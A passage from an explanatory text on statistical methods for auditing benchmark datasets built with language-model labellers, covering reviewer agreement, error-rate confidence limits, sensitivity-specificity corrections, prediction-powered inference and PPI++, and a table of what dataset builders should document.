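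Two reviewers should look up each answer independently, without seeing the model's label or knowing whether the pipeline kept the item. People who see a model's suggestion tend to accept it, as the experiment with health conversations showed. A third person can settle disagreements.

The auditor should also report how often the reviewers agreed before any discussion. Raw agreement can look high simply because most labels are correct. Cohen's κ allows for this:

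κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Berriche and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 94% of the verdicts they checked, but κ was only 0.68 because chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement. Nahum and colleagues' two experts initially agreed on only 76% of their examples. Human labels in an audit therefore also contain errors, but the corrections below treat them as true.

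### Zero errors in 100

A dataset can contain wrong labels even if an audit sample has none. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors among 100 random labels is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. Finding no errors in n random items gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the error rate, so an auditor would need about 300 items without an error to support a rate below 1%.

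In the takeover audit, the reviewer found five wrong labels in 100. The exact 95% range for the error rate is 1.6% to 11.3%, or about 10 to 68 wrong labels among the 600. Bosse and colleagues found four errors in 100 forecasting questions, which gives a similarly wide range. An audit of 100 items can rule out a terrible dataset, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

### Correcting for a labeller's known mistakes

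An auditor who knows how often a labeller makes each kind of mistake can correct the totals without fixing individual labels. Sensitivity is the labeller's recall for real takeovers, and specificity is the share of companies with no takeover that it marks "no". The observed share of "yes" labels combines correct detections and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

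Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the labeller marks 20% of 2,400 companies as acquired, with a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.98. The true rate is (0.20 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.81, or 22%. About 533 companies were therefore acquired, compared with the 480 that the labeller marked. The labeller missed about 91 real acquisitions and reported about 37 false ones, but the formula doesn't show which companies were mislabelled.

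Epidemiologists have used this correction since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. They stress that sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a human-labelled sample, so the margin of error has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. If the figures above came from 200 human-checked companies, 44 of which had been acquired, their variance formula gives a 95% range of about 18% to 26%. More than half of the variance comes from measuring sensitivity on only 44 acquired companies. They recommend a small pilot to decide how many items of each type people should check.

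The correction can also produce a negative rate. If the observed rate were 1%, the same formula would give −1.2%, because false alarms alone should produce a rate of 2%. A poor labeller causes a larger problem because it makes the denominator small. If sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.1, the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten.

### Correcting a model's score

The same formula can correct a tested model's score. If a share e of yes/no labels is wrong at random, sensitivity and specificity are both 1 − e, and the formula becomes

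true accuracy = (score − e) / (1 − 2e).

In the earlier example, two models were both 80% accurate on a dataset with 10% wrong labels. Model A, whose errors were independent of the labels, scored 74%, and the formula correctly returns 80%. Model B repeated all of the labels' mistakes and scored 90%. The formula raises this to 100%, which makes the self-bias worse.

The correction for B must use B's own error rates. The labels mark all of B's right answers as correct, but also half of its wrong ones, so the sensitivity is 1 and the specificity is 0.5. The formula then gives (0.90 + 0.5 − 1) / (1 + 0.5 − 1), or 80%.

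Correcting scores with the same judge error rates for every model can reverse a ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one model to judge two others' answers to biology questions. The sum of the judge's sensitivity and specificity was 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's. Corrections that assumed the same error rates for both produced a confident estimate with the wrong model ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting these figures separately for each model before relying on any correction.

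### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many model labels with a few human ones and doesn't need the model's sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for scientific data such as satellite images and protein structures. It takes the average of the model labels and adjusts it by the average error that people find in a random sample.

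For a mean, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ).

The first sum covers the N items that have only a model label f, and the second covers the n items that also have a human label y. For score correction, f is 1 if the tested model's answer matches the dataset's label, and y is 1 if the answer matches the blind human label.

Suppose a model scores 76% on the 500 unaudited takeover items. On the 100 audited items, it scores 77% against the dataset's labels but 72% against the human labels. The corrected score is 76 + (72 − 77), or 71%. This correction removes any advantage the model gets from repeating the labeller's mistakes, because that advantage is included in the difference between the two audited scores.

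*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate for yes/no marks. One part shrinks as the model labels more items, and the other shrinks as people label more. In the example, if the human labels changed the mark on nine of the 100 items, the margin of error would be about 6.9 points, compared with 8.8 points from the human labels alone. Reaching 6.9 points with human labels alone would take about 163 of them, a figure that *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the effective sample size.

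The method fails if the audited items are not a random sample. If reviewers check only flagged items, the average correction from those items will be far too large for the rest. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) also warn against double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. Double-dipping is using the same human labels to train the model and to correct its output. The model then looks more accurate on those items than it is elsewhere, and the margin of error is too small. A builder who used the audit sample to improve the labeller's prompt would make the same mistake.

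Poor model labels can make the original method less accurate than using the human labels alone. On one set of human preference data with 100 human labels, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its mean squared error was more than three times as large. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce this risk by giving the model labels a weight λ:

(λ/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λfⱼ).

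Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. A suitable λ can then be chosen from the data. On the same preference data, this version did slightly better than human labels alone, but it saved only about 3% of those labels.

The PPI++ paper states that its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone, but that guarantee applies only to large samples. With few human labels, the estimate of λ is unreliable. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that for normally distributed data with n human labels, the method helps only if the correlation between human and model labels is at least 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.10 with 100 human labels and 0.28 with 15.

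*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using a model's labels only if their squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and never correcting with fewer than 15 human labels. In the takeover example, the squared correlation is about 0.6. Arawjo also found that model scores need correcting even when they agree closely with human scores. In simulations with numerical scores, tests on uncorrected model scores were most likely to report false differences when agreement was "almost perfect".

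Rare labelling errors are especially hard to correct for. If 1% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. The correction is then zero, and the margin of error doesn't account for possible labelling errors. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that a related method's intervals missed the true value far too often when the event of interest was rare. When the sample contains no errors, the auditor should also report the 3/n limit.

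Researchers disagree about which correction is better. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula with sensitivity and specificity because it still works if the human-labelled sample has a different mix of correct and incorrect answers from the full dataset. But the formula assumes that the labeller's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, and PPI++ was more reliable in Fiedler's simulations. If an auditor can draw a random sample from the dataset itself, the mix will differ only by chance, so PPI++ is usually the better choice for a curated dataset.

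### What the documentation should report

An outside auditor can do little of this without records from the pipeline. Gema and colleagues found it hard to trace the causes of MMLU's errors because its builders had documented the labelling poorly. Berriche and colleagues found no published prompt, model settings or scoring program for another test, SecBench, so they had to choose their own. They published a list of each setting they kept, fixed or supplied, with its effect on scores where they could measure it.

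A dataset builder could publish a similar record for each stage of the pipeline:

| Stage | What to report |
|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Source, date of the copy, number of entries and known gaps |
| Language-model filter | Model version, full prompt, pass mark, numbers kept and dropped, and estimated precision and recall |
| Near-duplicate removal | Embedding model, text compared, threshold, number removed and share removed by mistake |
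| Web labeller | Model, search tool, dates of the searches, saved evidence, number of undetermined items, and sensitivity and specificity for each main group |
| Difficulty screen | Models used, rule for dropping items, number dropped and error rate before and after |
| Leak checks | Cutoff date, fields and pages checked, and number of leaks found |
| Audit | How the sample was drawn, what reviewers could see, their agreement, the errors found and the margin of error |
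| Release | Version number, every model that helped to build the dataset, and each later correction with its reason |

The builder should give ranges for the estimates, which builders often leave out. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. The builder should also publish the rejected items, or at least a random sample, so that others can check the filters. When someone corrects a label, the builder should give the dataset a new version number, because scores from before and after the correction are not comparable.
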